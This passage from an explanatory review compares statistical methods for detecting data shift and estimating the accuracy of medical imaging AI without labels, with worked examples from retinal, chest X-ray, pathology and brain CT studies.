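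### How many scans a clinic has to wait for

The table's columns leave out the images used to train the classifier test, and counting them makes the test look less practical. The rate of 81% for "100 test images" required 1,100 new photographs in total. Each patient in the Californian data contributed about four photographs, so 1,000 photographs come from about 250 patients and 30,000 from about 7,300. A clinic that screens 20 patients a day would need under three weeks to collect 1,000 photographs and about a year and a half to collect 30,000, with the model in use the whole time.

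Studies disagree about which test is best partly because classifier tests need some of the data for training. Rabanser and colleagues split a fixed sample of new images in half to train and test their classifier, and it did badly with 100 images or fewer. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) found the same pattern on an artificial benchmark, where classifier tests that used half their sample for training had less power than kernel tests that adapt to the data. With 90 data points per group, no test detected the difference more than 21% of the time.

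One way around the problem is to use a network already trained on other images. Roschewitz and colleagues ran MMD on summaries from networks trained without diagnoses, so they did not have to train anything for each new window. With 250 chest X-rays, this detected a change in the proportion of women in 85% of runs, and with 1,000 it did so in every run. A test of the model's scores detected the change less than 5% of the time. Sex is often visible on a chest X-ray, so the comparison with retinal photographs is not fair, and the results depended heavily on the choice of network. Still, 500 new images and at most 2,000 reference images were enough to detect most of the shifts they tried. They left out the classifier test because a hospital would have to train a new network for every window.

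Studies of other data give similar sample sizes. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for monitoring medical AI, used Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction on 34 measurements from patient records. With batches of 500 patients, the tests always detected when patients came from a different hospital and raised no false alarms when the hospital was the same.

A test on images usually raises more alarms than a test on the model's outputs. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and compared windows of 200 images. MMD raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations when applied to image summaries and 52% when applied to the model's outputs. Each version raised a false alarm in only one or two of 30 unaltered windows. But the extra alarms were not all useful. When the researchers changed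 the summaries in ways that could not affect any of the model's outputs, the image-based test raised an alarm every time and the output-based test never did.

For most clinics, it probably makes sense to start with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the model's scores, which takes almost no effort, and then add a test on image summaries from an existing network. The classifier test is worth the extra effort when a manufacturer can pool images from many clinics. Koch and colleagues also see manufacturers as the natural users, since European law requires them to monitor their products after sale. Koch and colleagues propose that an alarm should start an investigation into the cause and consequences of the shift, which may not lead to a correction.

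Whichever test a clinic uses, it should account for which images come from the same patient. Two photographs of the same person resemble each other more than photographs of different people, so 500 images from 125 patients contain less information than 500 images from 500 patients. A permutation test that shuffles images individually does not account for this and raises too many false alarms. For mammograms, Roschewitz and colleagues kept the four images from each examination together when they shuffled.

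When a shift is large, the choice of test hardly matters. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a model that finds tumours in microscope images of tissue. They compared a reference set from three hospitals with the same scanner to batches of 5,000 images from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner. MMD, a classifier test and two other measures of distance all showed a large shift at both hospitals, but the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the measures, was twice as large at the hospital where the AUC rose.

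## Chest X-rays: detected shifts that did not reduce accuracy

Guan and Zhou's tumour model improved at one hospital despite a real shift, so an alarm there would have flagged a harmless change. Such alarms still waste a hospital's time and money. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that statistical tests for shift can be too sensitive and lead to unnecessary retraining. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, finds that most research detects shifts without assessing their effect on performance. Two studies of chest X-rays assessed that effect, one with a real event and one with artificial shifts.

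### Detectable, relevant and harmful shifts

Badea and colleagues, who altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, distinguish three properties of a shift:

- A shift is detectable if a test can tell the new images, or numbers computed from them, from the reference set.
- It is relevant if it changes the scores that the model returns.
- It is harmful if it makes a particular measure of performance worse.

A claim that a shift did not reduce accuracy has to name the measure, because the same shift can worsen one measure and leave another unchanged. For example, a new scanner can raise every score, which changes the recall rate but not AUC.

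A shift can have some of these properties without the others. The end of pneumonia season is detectable and relevant, but it doesn't change a model's sensitivity or specificity. Pure concept shift is harmful, but no test can detect it without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) divides shifts more simply into those that lower a model's performance and those that don't.

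*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) explains why harmless shifts are easy to produce. A model's accuracy depends only on the share of cases it gets wrong, so the mix of cases it gets right can change completely without affecting accuracy. Suppose a model reads X-rays of 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds equally well, and a clinic's patients change from mostly old to mostly young. Hearts, bones and lungs look different at the two ages, so a test on the images will probably detect the change, but the error rate stays the same.

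That study used tabular data, such as bank records and hospital readmissions, instead of images. On four datasets where the model lost little accuracy (less than about 4.8 percentage points), all five standard shift detectors distinguished new data from old with an AUC of at least 0.9. Many hospitals would not consider a loss close to that limit harmless.

### COVID-19 at three Ontario hospital sites

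Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. The X-rays came from Trillium Health Partners, which runs three hospital sites in Mississauga, Ontario. The team fine-tuned a public neural network on 10,000 of the hospitals' X-rays from early 2016 to score each X-ray for 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

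COVID-19 changed the X-rays. Hazy patches in both lungs, which had been uncommon, became much more frequent from March 2020, and fewer people came in with other illnesses. Radiologists could see both changes without statistics.

For each X-ray, Kore and colleagues' detector combined the classifier's 14 scores with 512 numbers from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It then used an MMD test, the kernel comparison that Koch and colleagues used on retinal photographs, to compare 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the two periods.

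The detector raised an alarm for the first wave of COVID-19 and another for its end, each with a delay. The average AUC over the 14 findings stayed fairly steady throughout.

Some delay was inevitable because a 30-day window takes time to fill with the new kind of image. So few patients came at the start of the pandemic that the team had to lengthen some windows to find 500 X-rays. The reference images also moved forward in time, so the end of the wave registered as a shift too. If COVID-19 X-rays had kept arriving at the same rate, they would soon have been equally common in both periods and the alarm would have stopped, even though the images still differed from those used to validate the model. A hospital needs a fixed reference set to check whether its model is still working within its validated range.

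### How large a shift has to be

Kore and colleagues also created shifts by changing the mix of patients. They took 4,000 X-rays with the usual mix as a reference and built a second set of 4,000 in which a fixed share came from a single group. For a "5% rise" in patients aged 18 to 35, 3,800 X-rays had the usual mix and the other 200 came from that age group. They raised the share in steps up to 50% and repeated each step ten times.

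The combined detector noticed a 5% rise in patients aged 18 to 35, but it took a 30% rise to detect more inpatients or more patients aged 65 and over. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because adding a group that is already common changes the mix less:

| Group added | Usual share of patients | Rise needed for an alarm | Share of patients after that rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 6% | 5% | about 11% |
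| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 30% | about 73% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | about 70% |

(The last column follows from the way the sets were built.)

Even so, detection required a change of about 5 percentage points for the young group and about 11 for the older group. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. They first guessed that changes in rare groups are easier to detect, as the retinal results for ethnicity might also suggest, but changes in inpatients were easier to detect than changes in outpatients, even though outpatients made up only 19% of patients. They point out that this raises a fairness problem, because if a detector is less sensitive to changes among older patients, the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the model is safe for them.

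Detection depended as much on the number of X-rays as on the patient group. When the team increased the share of men, comparing two sets of 500 X-rays never gave a p-value below 0.1, even at the largest increase. With 4,000 X-rays in each set, the p-value fell below 0.05 when the share of men rose by 40%, for example from 50% to 70% of patients. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

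COVID-19 triggered the alarm with only 500 X-rays in each set, so it must have changed the images far more than a moderate shift in the proportion of men does.

Tests on large samples have the opposite problem of flagging trivial differences. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) applied Kore and colleagues' MMD approach to chest X-rays from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, again from before and during the pandemic. The p-value regularly dropped below the alarm threshold when no substantial shift had occurred. The paper recommends tracking the size of the difference, with a margin of uncertainty, instead of the p-value.

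In most of Kore and colleagues' artificial shifts, as in the pandemic, the average AUC hardly changed. A test on the 14 scores alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined detector, so many of these shifts changed the model's outputs with little effect on how well it ranked patients. Comparing scores instead of images therefore does not remove all the alarms for harmless shifts.

### Moving the features without moving the scores

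Kore and colleagues showed that AUC stayed steady, but they could not rule out harm from the shift, because some other measure might have fallen. Badea and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing shifts that could not affect the model's outputs.

They used two public classifiers with the same design. One had learned from X-rays from Stanford's hospital and the other from the MIMIC-CXR collection, and both returned scores for five findings that the study used, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Most of such a network converts an X-ray into a list of 1,024 numbers, called its features. The last layer then calculates each finding's raw score as a weighted sum of the features:

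z = Wh + b

Here h is the list of features, W is a table with one row of weights for each finding, b is a list of constants and z is the list of raw scores. If the features change by v, the scores change by Wv. For some v, the positive and negative contributions cancel exactly, so Wv is zero and the scores stay the same.

Any change v can be turned into one of these by subtracting the part that the last layer responds to:

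v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a version of division that works for tables of numbers. Suppose a model has two features and its only score is their sum, so W = (1, 1). The feature change v = (3, 1) would raise the score by 4. WWᵀ is 2, so the formula subtracts 4/2 = 2 from each feature change and leaves v_null = (1, −1). Adding this to any patient's features raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1, so the score does not change.

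With 1,024 features and five scores, the features can move in 1,019 independent directions without changing any score. For their strictest test, Badea and colleagues kept all 18 outputs of the released models unchanged. That left 1,013 directions rather than 1,006, because seven of the outputs have weights so close to zero that they return practically the same value for every X-ray. Two of the seven are labelled "nodule" and "mass". A hospital that monitors a model's outputs should first check for ones like these, since they cannot reveal a shift.

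The researchers took the direction in which the reference X-rays varied most, applied the formula, and added the result to the features of 2,000 X-rays. They did this at three sizes for each of the two models. The feature-based test raised an alarm in all six cases, and the output-based test raised none. The largest change in any score was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

The six alarms are the informative result, because the algebra already implies that the output-based test would detect nothing. The alarms were correct, since the features had changed, yet no patient's score was different. The changes were also realistic in size, falling towards the upper end of the range that the 30 image alterations produced.

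An actual change of scanner would not move features only in directions that the last layer ignores. Badea and colleagues measured how much of the feature change from their 30 alterations lay in those directions. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the change (measured by squared size) lay in ignored directions and 13% in directions that affect the five scores. A random change of the same size would have only 0.5% in the directions that affect the scores, so the alterations affected the scores much more than a random change would. Still, most of the change that the feature-based test detected was irrelevant to the scores.

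The feature-based test also missed some shifts. To save computation, it reduced the 1,024 features to the 64 combinations that varied most in the reference set. When the researchers shifted the features only in directions outside those 64, the test raised no alarm in any of six cases.

Both the feature-based and the output-based test could miss a shift that changed every score. Badea and colleagues calculated the smallest feature change that would add a fixed amount to each raw score, and tried it at three sizes. On the original two models, the feature-based test detected 83% of these changes and the output-based test detected 50%. On two further models, tested later, the output-based test caught all four of the larger changes and the feature-based test caught none of the six, so neither test can replace the other.

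### Which signals predicted harm

The alarm rates of 97% for feature-based monitoring and 52% for output-based monitoring cover 30 alterations, made by applying ten kinds of change, including brightness, blur, rotation and lower resolution, at three strengths each. The feature-based test detected 90% of the mildest alterations, such as a small increase in brightness.

To find out whether any label-free signal could predict damage, Badea and colleagues needed a measure of damage. They chose the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what was true:

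Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the model's probability for a finding, and y is 1 if the patient is labeled as having it and 0 otherwise. A probability of 0.8 contributes 0.04 if the finding is present and 0.64 if it is absent, so lower scores are better. After the researchers calibrated the models' probabilities, both models scored about 0.056 on the unaltered X-rays.

For each signal, they used nine of the ten kinds of alteration on one model to learn how the rise in the Brier score grew with the signal. They then predicted the rise for the tenth kind on the other model. A useful signal had to predict the rise more accurately than two simple guesses, one based on the average rise across the other nine kinds and one based on the strength of the alteration.

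The best signal was the simplest output-based one, the distance between the average probabilities in the window and in the reference set. Its predictions were off by 0.0068 on average, compared with 0.0148 for the guess based on the average rise. Two other output-based signals, MMD applied to the probabilities and the distance between average raw scores, also beat both guesses after correction for the number of comparisons. The feature-based signals did no better than the guesses, with errors of 0.0153 and 0.0164.

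Output signals did not have the lowest error for every kind of harm. The table gives each signal's error divided by the error of the guess based on the average, so a value below 1 means the signal did better than that guess. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of flagged patients who have the finding, and it depends on the decision threshold.

| Signal | Rise in Brier score | Fall in AUC | Fall in F1 |
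|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Distance between average raw scores | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Distance between average features | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The ranking reversed because the three measures are sensitive to different errors. If an alteration makes the model report higher probabilities for everybody, the average probability rises and the Brier score usually gets worse, but AUC can stay the same because it measures only how the model ranks patients. The shifts that added a fixed amount to every raw score raised the Brier score slightly in all six cases and left AUC unchanged. F1 changes only when patients cross the threshold, and an equal rise in all scores may push many across it or very few.

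The average probability still ranked the alterations roughly correctly by how much they reduced AUC and F1, but it got the size of the reductions wrong. A hospital could perhaps use it to decide which alarms to look at first, but not to estimate how much AUC had fallen. MMD on the probabilities was never the best signal, but it beat the guess in all three columns, so it is a reasonable choice for a hospital that cares about more than one measure. Only the Brier comparison was planned in advance with significance tests, so the AUC and F1 columns are weaker evidence.

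### How far the artificial shifts can be trusted

A computer made all 30 alterations. They resemble things that go wrong in radiology, but Badea and colleagues did not check them against any particular scanner or hospital, and none of them changed the patients, the mix of diseases or the way staff worked. The alarm rates of 97% and 52% therefore describe these alterations and don't predict what share of real shifts each test would catch.

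The models were also weak. The study's rules required an average AUC of at least 0.75 on the new X-rays, and the two models reached 0.733 and 0.714. The rules did not cover the case where both failed; the researchers kept both models, disclosed the decision, and limited their claims to what the signals measure. The ranking of the signals could change with a stronger model, which has more accuracy to lose and whose scores might respond differently to blur or noise.

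They then repeated the experiment with two newer network designs, whose AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772 were above the threshold. The main contrast held, with the feature-based test raising an alarm in all six cases where the scores could not change and the output-based test in none. It also held for the image alterations, where the feature-based test raised 57 alarms out of 60 and the output-based test 36. Most of these cases did very little damage, with a median rise in the Brier score of 0.0006 for one model and 0.0004 for the other. A hospital responding to every feature alarm would therefore have spent most of its time on changes that barely affected the model's probabilities.

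The finding about which signals predict harm held up less well in the repeat. The average probability was again the best predictor of a worse Brier score, but the feature-based signals also beat the guess. The repeat used the same X-rays and alterations, and the researchers designed it after the main analysis. The reliable conclusion is the narrower one that a feature alarm alone is not evidence that a model has become less accurate.

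### Why a harmless alarm may still justify a check

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, combined image headers, image features and model scores into one number, and reported that this number was a strong proxy for AUC under simulated shifts. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* describes a later version of the same system. Performance at Massachusetts General was stable while the number stayed within its limits. When the number went far outside them, performance became unpredictable and sometimes improved. The developers now describe the system as an early warning that does not directly predict a loss of accuracy.

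Kore and colleagues argue instead that a steady average AUC is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Their average covers 14 findings, so the AUC for one could fall by 0.14 while the average fell by only 0.01. When they simulated a shift towards one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while F1 for single findings was more sensitive. This doesn't prove that the averages hid a real decline, because Kore and colleagues also found the results for single findings very noisy, and some of 14 measures will always move by chance.

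A clearer example is Massachusetts General, where fewer than 20% of chest X-rays were taken with the beam entering from the front before the summer of 2020, and more than 40% were by the middle of that year. Over the same period, the model's AUC for detecting an enlarged heart fell notably. The heart looks larger in these images because it lies further from the detector than in a standard X-ray, where the beam enters through the back. A radiologist or technician could find this cause quickly because the direction of the beam is recorded with each image. An average over all of the model's findings would have diluted the drop.

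Average AUC also leaves out COVID-19, which matters for the Ontario result, because the list of 14 findings predates the pandemic. A model can rank patients on all 14 as well as before and still be of little use for a disease that many hospital patients have.

The labels may also be wrong. Kore and colleagues took theirs from radiology reports, using software that searches the text for each finding. In *Trillium Health Partners Adult Posteroanterior Chest Radiograph External Test Set (2016–2020)*, Ahluwalia, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) checked the same software on 502 reports from these hospitals. It was 94% accurate compared with manual labels, and it had particular trouble with descriptions of enlarged hearts and with subtle negations. Errors like these could hide a small drop in AUC. Kore and colleagues add that a shift can affect the labelling software too. Earlier research had found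 more negative language in the notes of obese patients, so if a hospital started treating more of them, the automatic labels might become less accurate at the same time as the model.

A shift alarm can also show that the patients a hospital checks no longer match its current patient mix. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital where 90% of patients are men. Each month, staff check 90 alerts for men and 10 for women, and they will stop using the model if more than 10% of its alerts are false. They find 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, which is 9% overall and below the limit. If the patient mix then reverses and 90% are women, staff who keep checking 90 men and 10 women will still find 9%. The true rate will be about 19%, because one in five alerts for women is false. (Kore and colleagues give 23%, but their counts work out at 19%.) Staff would not see the fall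 in performance, so a shift detector would be their only warning.

Kore and colleagues therefore see a shift alarm mainly as a reason to measure performance again. Where labels are expensive, the hospital would buy them only after an alarm. It would also be buying them after false alarms and harmless shifts, so this works best if a cheaper check comes first. Badea and colleagues suggest that if the features have shifted but the scores have not, the hospital should check scanner settings, image processing and whether the right scans are reaching the model. They would recalibrate the model or return to an earlier version only if the scores, new labels or a rule agreed in advance also pointed to a problem.

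## Estimating accuracy without labels: chest X-rays and brain scans

A hospital mainly wants to know how often its model is now wrong, which a shift test doesn't measure. Several methods try to estimate this from unlabelled scans. Each learns a rule from the labelled reference set, such as how often the model is right when its score is 0.9, and applies that rule to the new scans.

### Counting the expected errors

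A model is calibrated if its scores are true probabilities, so that 80% of the scans scoring 0.8 show the disease. With a calibrated model, one can add up the expected errors without knowing which scans are wrong. Suppose the decision threshold is 0.5 and five new scans score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Score | Flagged? | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
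| 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| 0.2 | No | | | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | No | | | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected total | | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The estimated sensitivity is 2.4/(2.4 + 0.3), or about 0.89, and the estimated accuracy is (2.4 + 1.7)/5, or 0.82.

Now suppose the clinic has 500 scans, 100 at each of these scores, and then buys a new scanner. The new machine blurs small lesions, so some ill patients score lower than before, and its extra noise makes some healthy patients score higher. The mix of scores happens to stay the same:

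| Score | Scans | Ill patients, old scanner | Ill patients, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 500 | 270 | 270 |

The model used to catch 240 of the 270 ill patients (89%) and now catches 195 (72%). The estimate stays at 89% because it uses only the scores, and an output-based test would miss the change for the same reason. If the new scanner had pushed the scores towards the extremes, to 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05, the estimated sensitivity would have risen to 95% whether or not the model had improved.

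This method therefore assumes that the scores stay calibrated on the new scans. Pure covariate shift can break that assumption too, because patients with different risks of disease can get the same score. Suppose the reference scans scoring 0.8 come from equal numbers of young and old patients, and 90% of the young patients and 70% of the old ones are ill. If the clinic then sees only old patients, a score of 0.8 means a 70% chance of disease.

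One remedy is to give more weight to reference scans that resemble the new ones. Garg and colleagues note that this gives the right error rate under pure covariate shift, as long as the reference set covers every kind of new scan. This is hard with images because it requires estimating how much more common each kind of image has become. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator for covariate shift, but for tabular data.

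### Setting a cut-off on confidence

Neural networks are often overconfident, so Garg and colleagues proposed a method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), that doesn't take the scores literally. A model's confidence in its answer is the score itself if it flags the scan, and 1 minus the score if it doesn't (with a threshold of 0.5). ATC works in three steps:

1. Use the labels to find the model's accuracy on the reference set.
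2. Choose a cut-off t so that the share of reference scans with confidence above t equals that accuracy.
3. Estimate the accuracy on new scans as the share of them with confidence above t.

For example, suppose ten reference scans have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.55, and the model is right on eight of them. The cut-off has to fall between 0.64 and 0.73, so 0.70 works. If six of the next ten scans have a confidence above 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 60%.

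The estimate is correct even if the model gets some scans above the cut-off wrong, as long as it gets the same number below the cut-off right. Step 2 makes the two numbers equal on the reference set, and ATC assumes that they stay equal after the shift.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on everyday photographs, satellite images, microscope images of cells, and text. On new versions of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for the model's average confidence. When the new images showed kinds of objects missing from the training set, such as unfamiliar types of animal within a familiar category, ATC's estimates were off by 7 to 18 points, though the other methods did worse. A hospital that starts using a model developed on adults to read children's scans might have a similar problem.

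### Chest X-rays from three collections

Accuracy can be misleading for a medical model, because if 5% of patients are ill, a model that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) therefore extended ATC to estimate the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. They set one confidence cut-off for flagged scans, so that the share above it on the reference set matched the model's precision (the share of flagged patients who are ill). They set another for unflagged scans, matched to the share of unflagged patients who are healthy. If 100 new scans are flagged and 80 of them are above the first cut-off, the estimate is 80 true positives and 20 false positives.

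They did the same with another method, difference of confidences. It starts from the accuracy on the reference set and subtracts any fall in average confidence. If average confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.85, the estimated accuracy drops by five percentage points.

The X-rays came from three public collections: CheXpert Plus (223,228 images), PadChest (160,861) and NIH (112,120). Flühmann and colleagues trained a separate network on each collection for each of three findings: fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They tested each of the nine networks on all three collections and compared the estimates with the results from the labels. The table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, on collections the network was not trained on.

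| Estimator | Accuracy | Specificity | Sensitivity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected counts | 6.4 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 47.6 | 7.9 |
| ATC, one cut-off | 6.4 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 23.6 | 5.2 |
| ATC, two cut-offs | 2.8 | 3.1 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| Difference of confidences | 6.8 | 7.5 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| Difference of confidences, flagged and unflagged separately | 3.6 | 3.5 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

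ATC with two cut-offs was the best overall. Its error was 2.8 points for accuracy but averaged 10.5 points for sensitivity, so a true sensitivity of 80% could easily be estimated as 70% or 90%. The accuracy error makes the method look better than it is. When few patients have a finding, accuracy depends mostly on the patients without it, so a large error in sensitivity hardly changes accuracy. On X-rays from the network's own collection, the method was off by 4.0 points for sensitivity and 0.4 for accuracy.

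Expected counts had an error of 47 points on precision even without a shift, because the networks were poorly calibrated. Flühmann and colleagues tried two standard ways of correcting the scores. Correcting each class separately greatly reduced the calibration error, but neither method consistently improved the estimates. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about this approach. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects each class separately because rare classes distort the scores, and they report better estimates than earlier methods on ordinary and medical images with acquisition shifts.

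Flühmann and colleagues also created two shifts. In the first, they added a pair of white vertical bars to some X-rays so that, in 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient had fluid around the lungs and absent if not. The network learned to rely on the bars. Its performance fell as the researchers increased the share of test images in which the bars didn't match the diagnosis. The estimates fell too, but by less, so they overstated the model's performance on the patients it handled worst. If a hospital's X-rays lose some feature that the model has wrongly relied on, the estimates will probably show a decline but understate it.

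The second shift changed the share of patients with fluid from 38% to values between 5% and 95%, and every estimator had trouble. The pneumonia model from the first section shows why. It flags X-rays with a certain shadow, and when 10% of patients have pneumonia, the calibrated scores are 0.47 with the shadow and 0.024 without it. When the season ends and only 2% have pneumonia, 114 of every 1,000 X-rays still show the shadow. Using the old scores, the expected counts are 54 true positives (114 × 0.47) and 21 false negatives (886 × 0.024), but the actual counts are 16 and 4.

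| | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia per 1,000 | 75 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 80% |
| Precision | 47% | 14% |

The estimated sensitivity falls although the true sensitivity has not changed, and the estimated precision stays the same although the true precision has fallen sharply. In Flühmann and colleagues' experiment, the original forms of ATC and difference of confidences, applied directly to one measure at a time, estimated sensitivity and specificity well after the change in prevalence but could not track precision. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend using these estimators together with methods that detect a shift and identify its type.

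### Predicting errors with a second model

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. This can be easier than diagnosis, since the second model only has to recognize the kinds of scan that the first one handles badly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to build an alarm with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

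They first train the error predictor on labelled data. On further labelled data, they search for a cut-off on the predicted error that catches as many high-error cases as possible while keeping false alarms to at most 20% of the selected cases. After deployment, they track the share of new cases above the cut-off.

Suppose the predictor selects 10% of the reference scans, of which 8 percentage points are truly high-error scans and 2 are mistakes. Later it selects 16% of the new scans. If mistakes still account for at most 2 percentage points, at least 14% of the new scans are high-error, so the model has become worse. The alarm goes off when the increase exceeds the margins for chance.

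The margins come from a confidence sequence, a set of confidence intervals that all hold simultaneously over time. A hospital can therefore check after each scan without accumulating false alarms, as happens with a weekly shift test. Amoukou and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising an alarm when errors have not increased stays below a limit set in advance, such as 5%, whether or not the data have shifted.

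The proof assumes that the average share of mistaken selections never rises above its level on the reference set. A new scanner could easily violate this assumption, for example by adding a faint grid pattern that raises the error predictor's scores but doesn't affect the diagnostic model. The extra 6% of selected scans could then all be correctly diagnosed. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed shifts, and a predictor trained on old errors may not detect a new kind.

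The method can also be slow because it compares the reference set with the average since deployment, not with a recent window. Suppose the selected share jumps from 8% to 16% after 100,000 good scans, and the alarm triggers when the average has risen by one point. That would take about 14,300 more scans, compared with 1,400 if the jump came after 10,000.

Amoukou and colleagues tested their method mainly on tabular data. In one experiment they trained models on 2014 US census records and applied each to other states and years, giving 250 cases. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were unnecessary. On average the alarm came about 430 records after the shift began. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

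Their image example used photographs of celebrities and a network that often misclassified men with blond hair. The error predictor explained only 35% of the variation in the network's errors, but the alarm level rose almost as it would have with the true errors. There is less evidence from medical images. Badea and colleagues included an error predictor of this kind in their comparison of chest X-ray signals, but they describe their version as weak and not a full test of the method.

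### Disagreement between models

If two models trained for the same task give different answers, at least one is wrong. One way to estimate a model's error rate, which Garg and colleagues included in their comparison, is to train a second copy on the same data with different random settings and measure the share of images on which the two copies disagree.

The estimate is right only if the two copies share half of their mistakes. Suppose each copy is wrong on 10 of every 100 scans, and 5 of those mistakes are shared. Each copy then makes 5 mistakes that the other avoids, so they disagree on 10 scans, which matches the error rate. If a new scanner hides lesions from both copies on another 20 scans, each is wrong on 30, but they still disagree on only 10, so the estimate misses the increase.

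Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement to raise an alarm, not to estimate the error rate. Their method, D3M, learns a range of plausible settings for a network's last layer instead of a single one. To test a window, it draws many versions of the network from that range and finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. It does the same for many samples of reference images, and raises an alarm if the window's maximum disagreement exceeds that of 90% of those samples. The hospital doesn't need the training data to run D3M.

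They tested D3M on microscope images of lymph nodes from different hospitals, where the change of hospital was known to worsen the model's performance. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm at a 10% significance level.

| Method | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Test of the model's scores | 16% | 38% | 87% |
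| MMD with a deep kernel | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Classifier test | 11% | 59% | 59% |

These windows are far smaller than the hundreds of retinal photographs that Koch and colleagues' tests usually needed, but a 10% significance level makes every method look more sensitive than 5% would. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points for 10 images. Detectron did slightly better with 10 and 20 images, but it needs the original training data and must adjust a network for every window.

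The lymph node comparison used only a harmful shift, so it doesn't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones in images. The evidence that it can comes from hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then monitored it in half-year periods. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods.

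Disagreement can also help a hospital choose between models, which requires only their ranking, not their exact accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models for a new hospital by how much auxiliary classifiers disagree. In the best case, the rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, meaning only one pair of neighbouring models was swapped.

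### Five networks checking a brain haemorrhage detector

Hospitals can't see the internal settings or training data of most commercial products, so they can't sample versions of them as D3M does. But a hospital can train its own networks for the same task and compare their answers with the product's. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, did this at Stanford for an FDA-cleared product that checks CT scans for bleeding in the skull and outputs only yes or no.

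They trained five networks of different designs on 18,370 public CT studies, then ran them and the product on 2,919 studies from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a haemorrhage. For each study they counted how many of the five networks agreed with the product.

| Product's answer | All five networks agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage, correct | 632 | 151 |
| Haemorrhage, wrong | 21 | 39 |
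| No haemorrhage, correct | 847 | 697 |
| No haemorrhage, wrong | 117 | 415 |

(Fang and colleagues list these counts as "positive" and "negative". They match the numbers of patients with and without a haemorrhage only if the words refer to the product's answers.)

The product was wrong on 592 studies (20%), and at least one network disagreed on 454 of those. But at least one network disagreed on 45% of all studies, so the disagreement rate is not a usable estimate of the error rate. Disagreement works better for sorting cases, since the product was wrong on 35% of the studies with any disagreement and 9% of those with full agreement.

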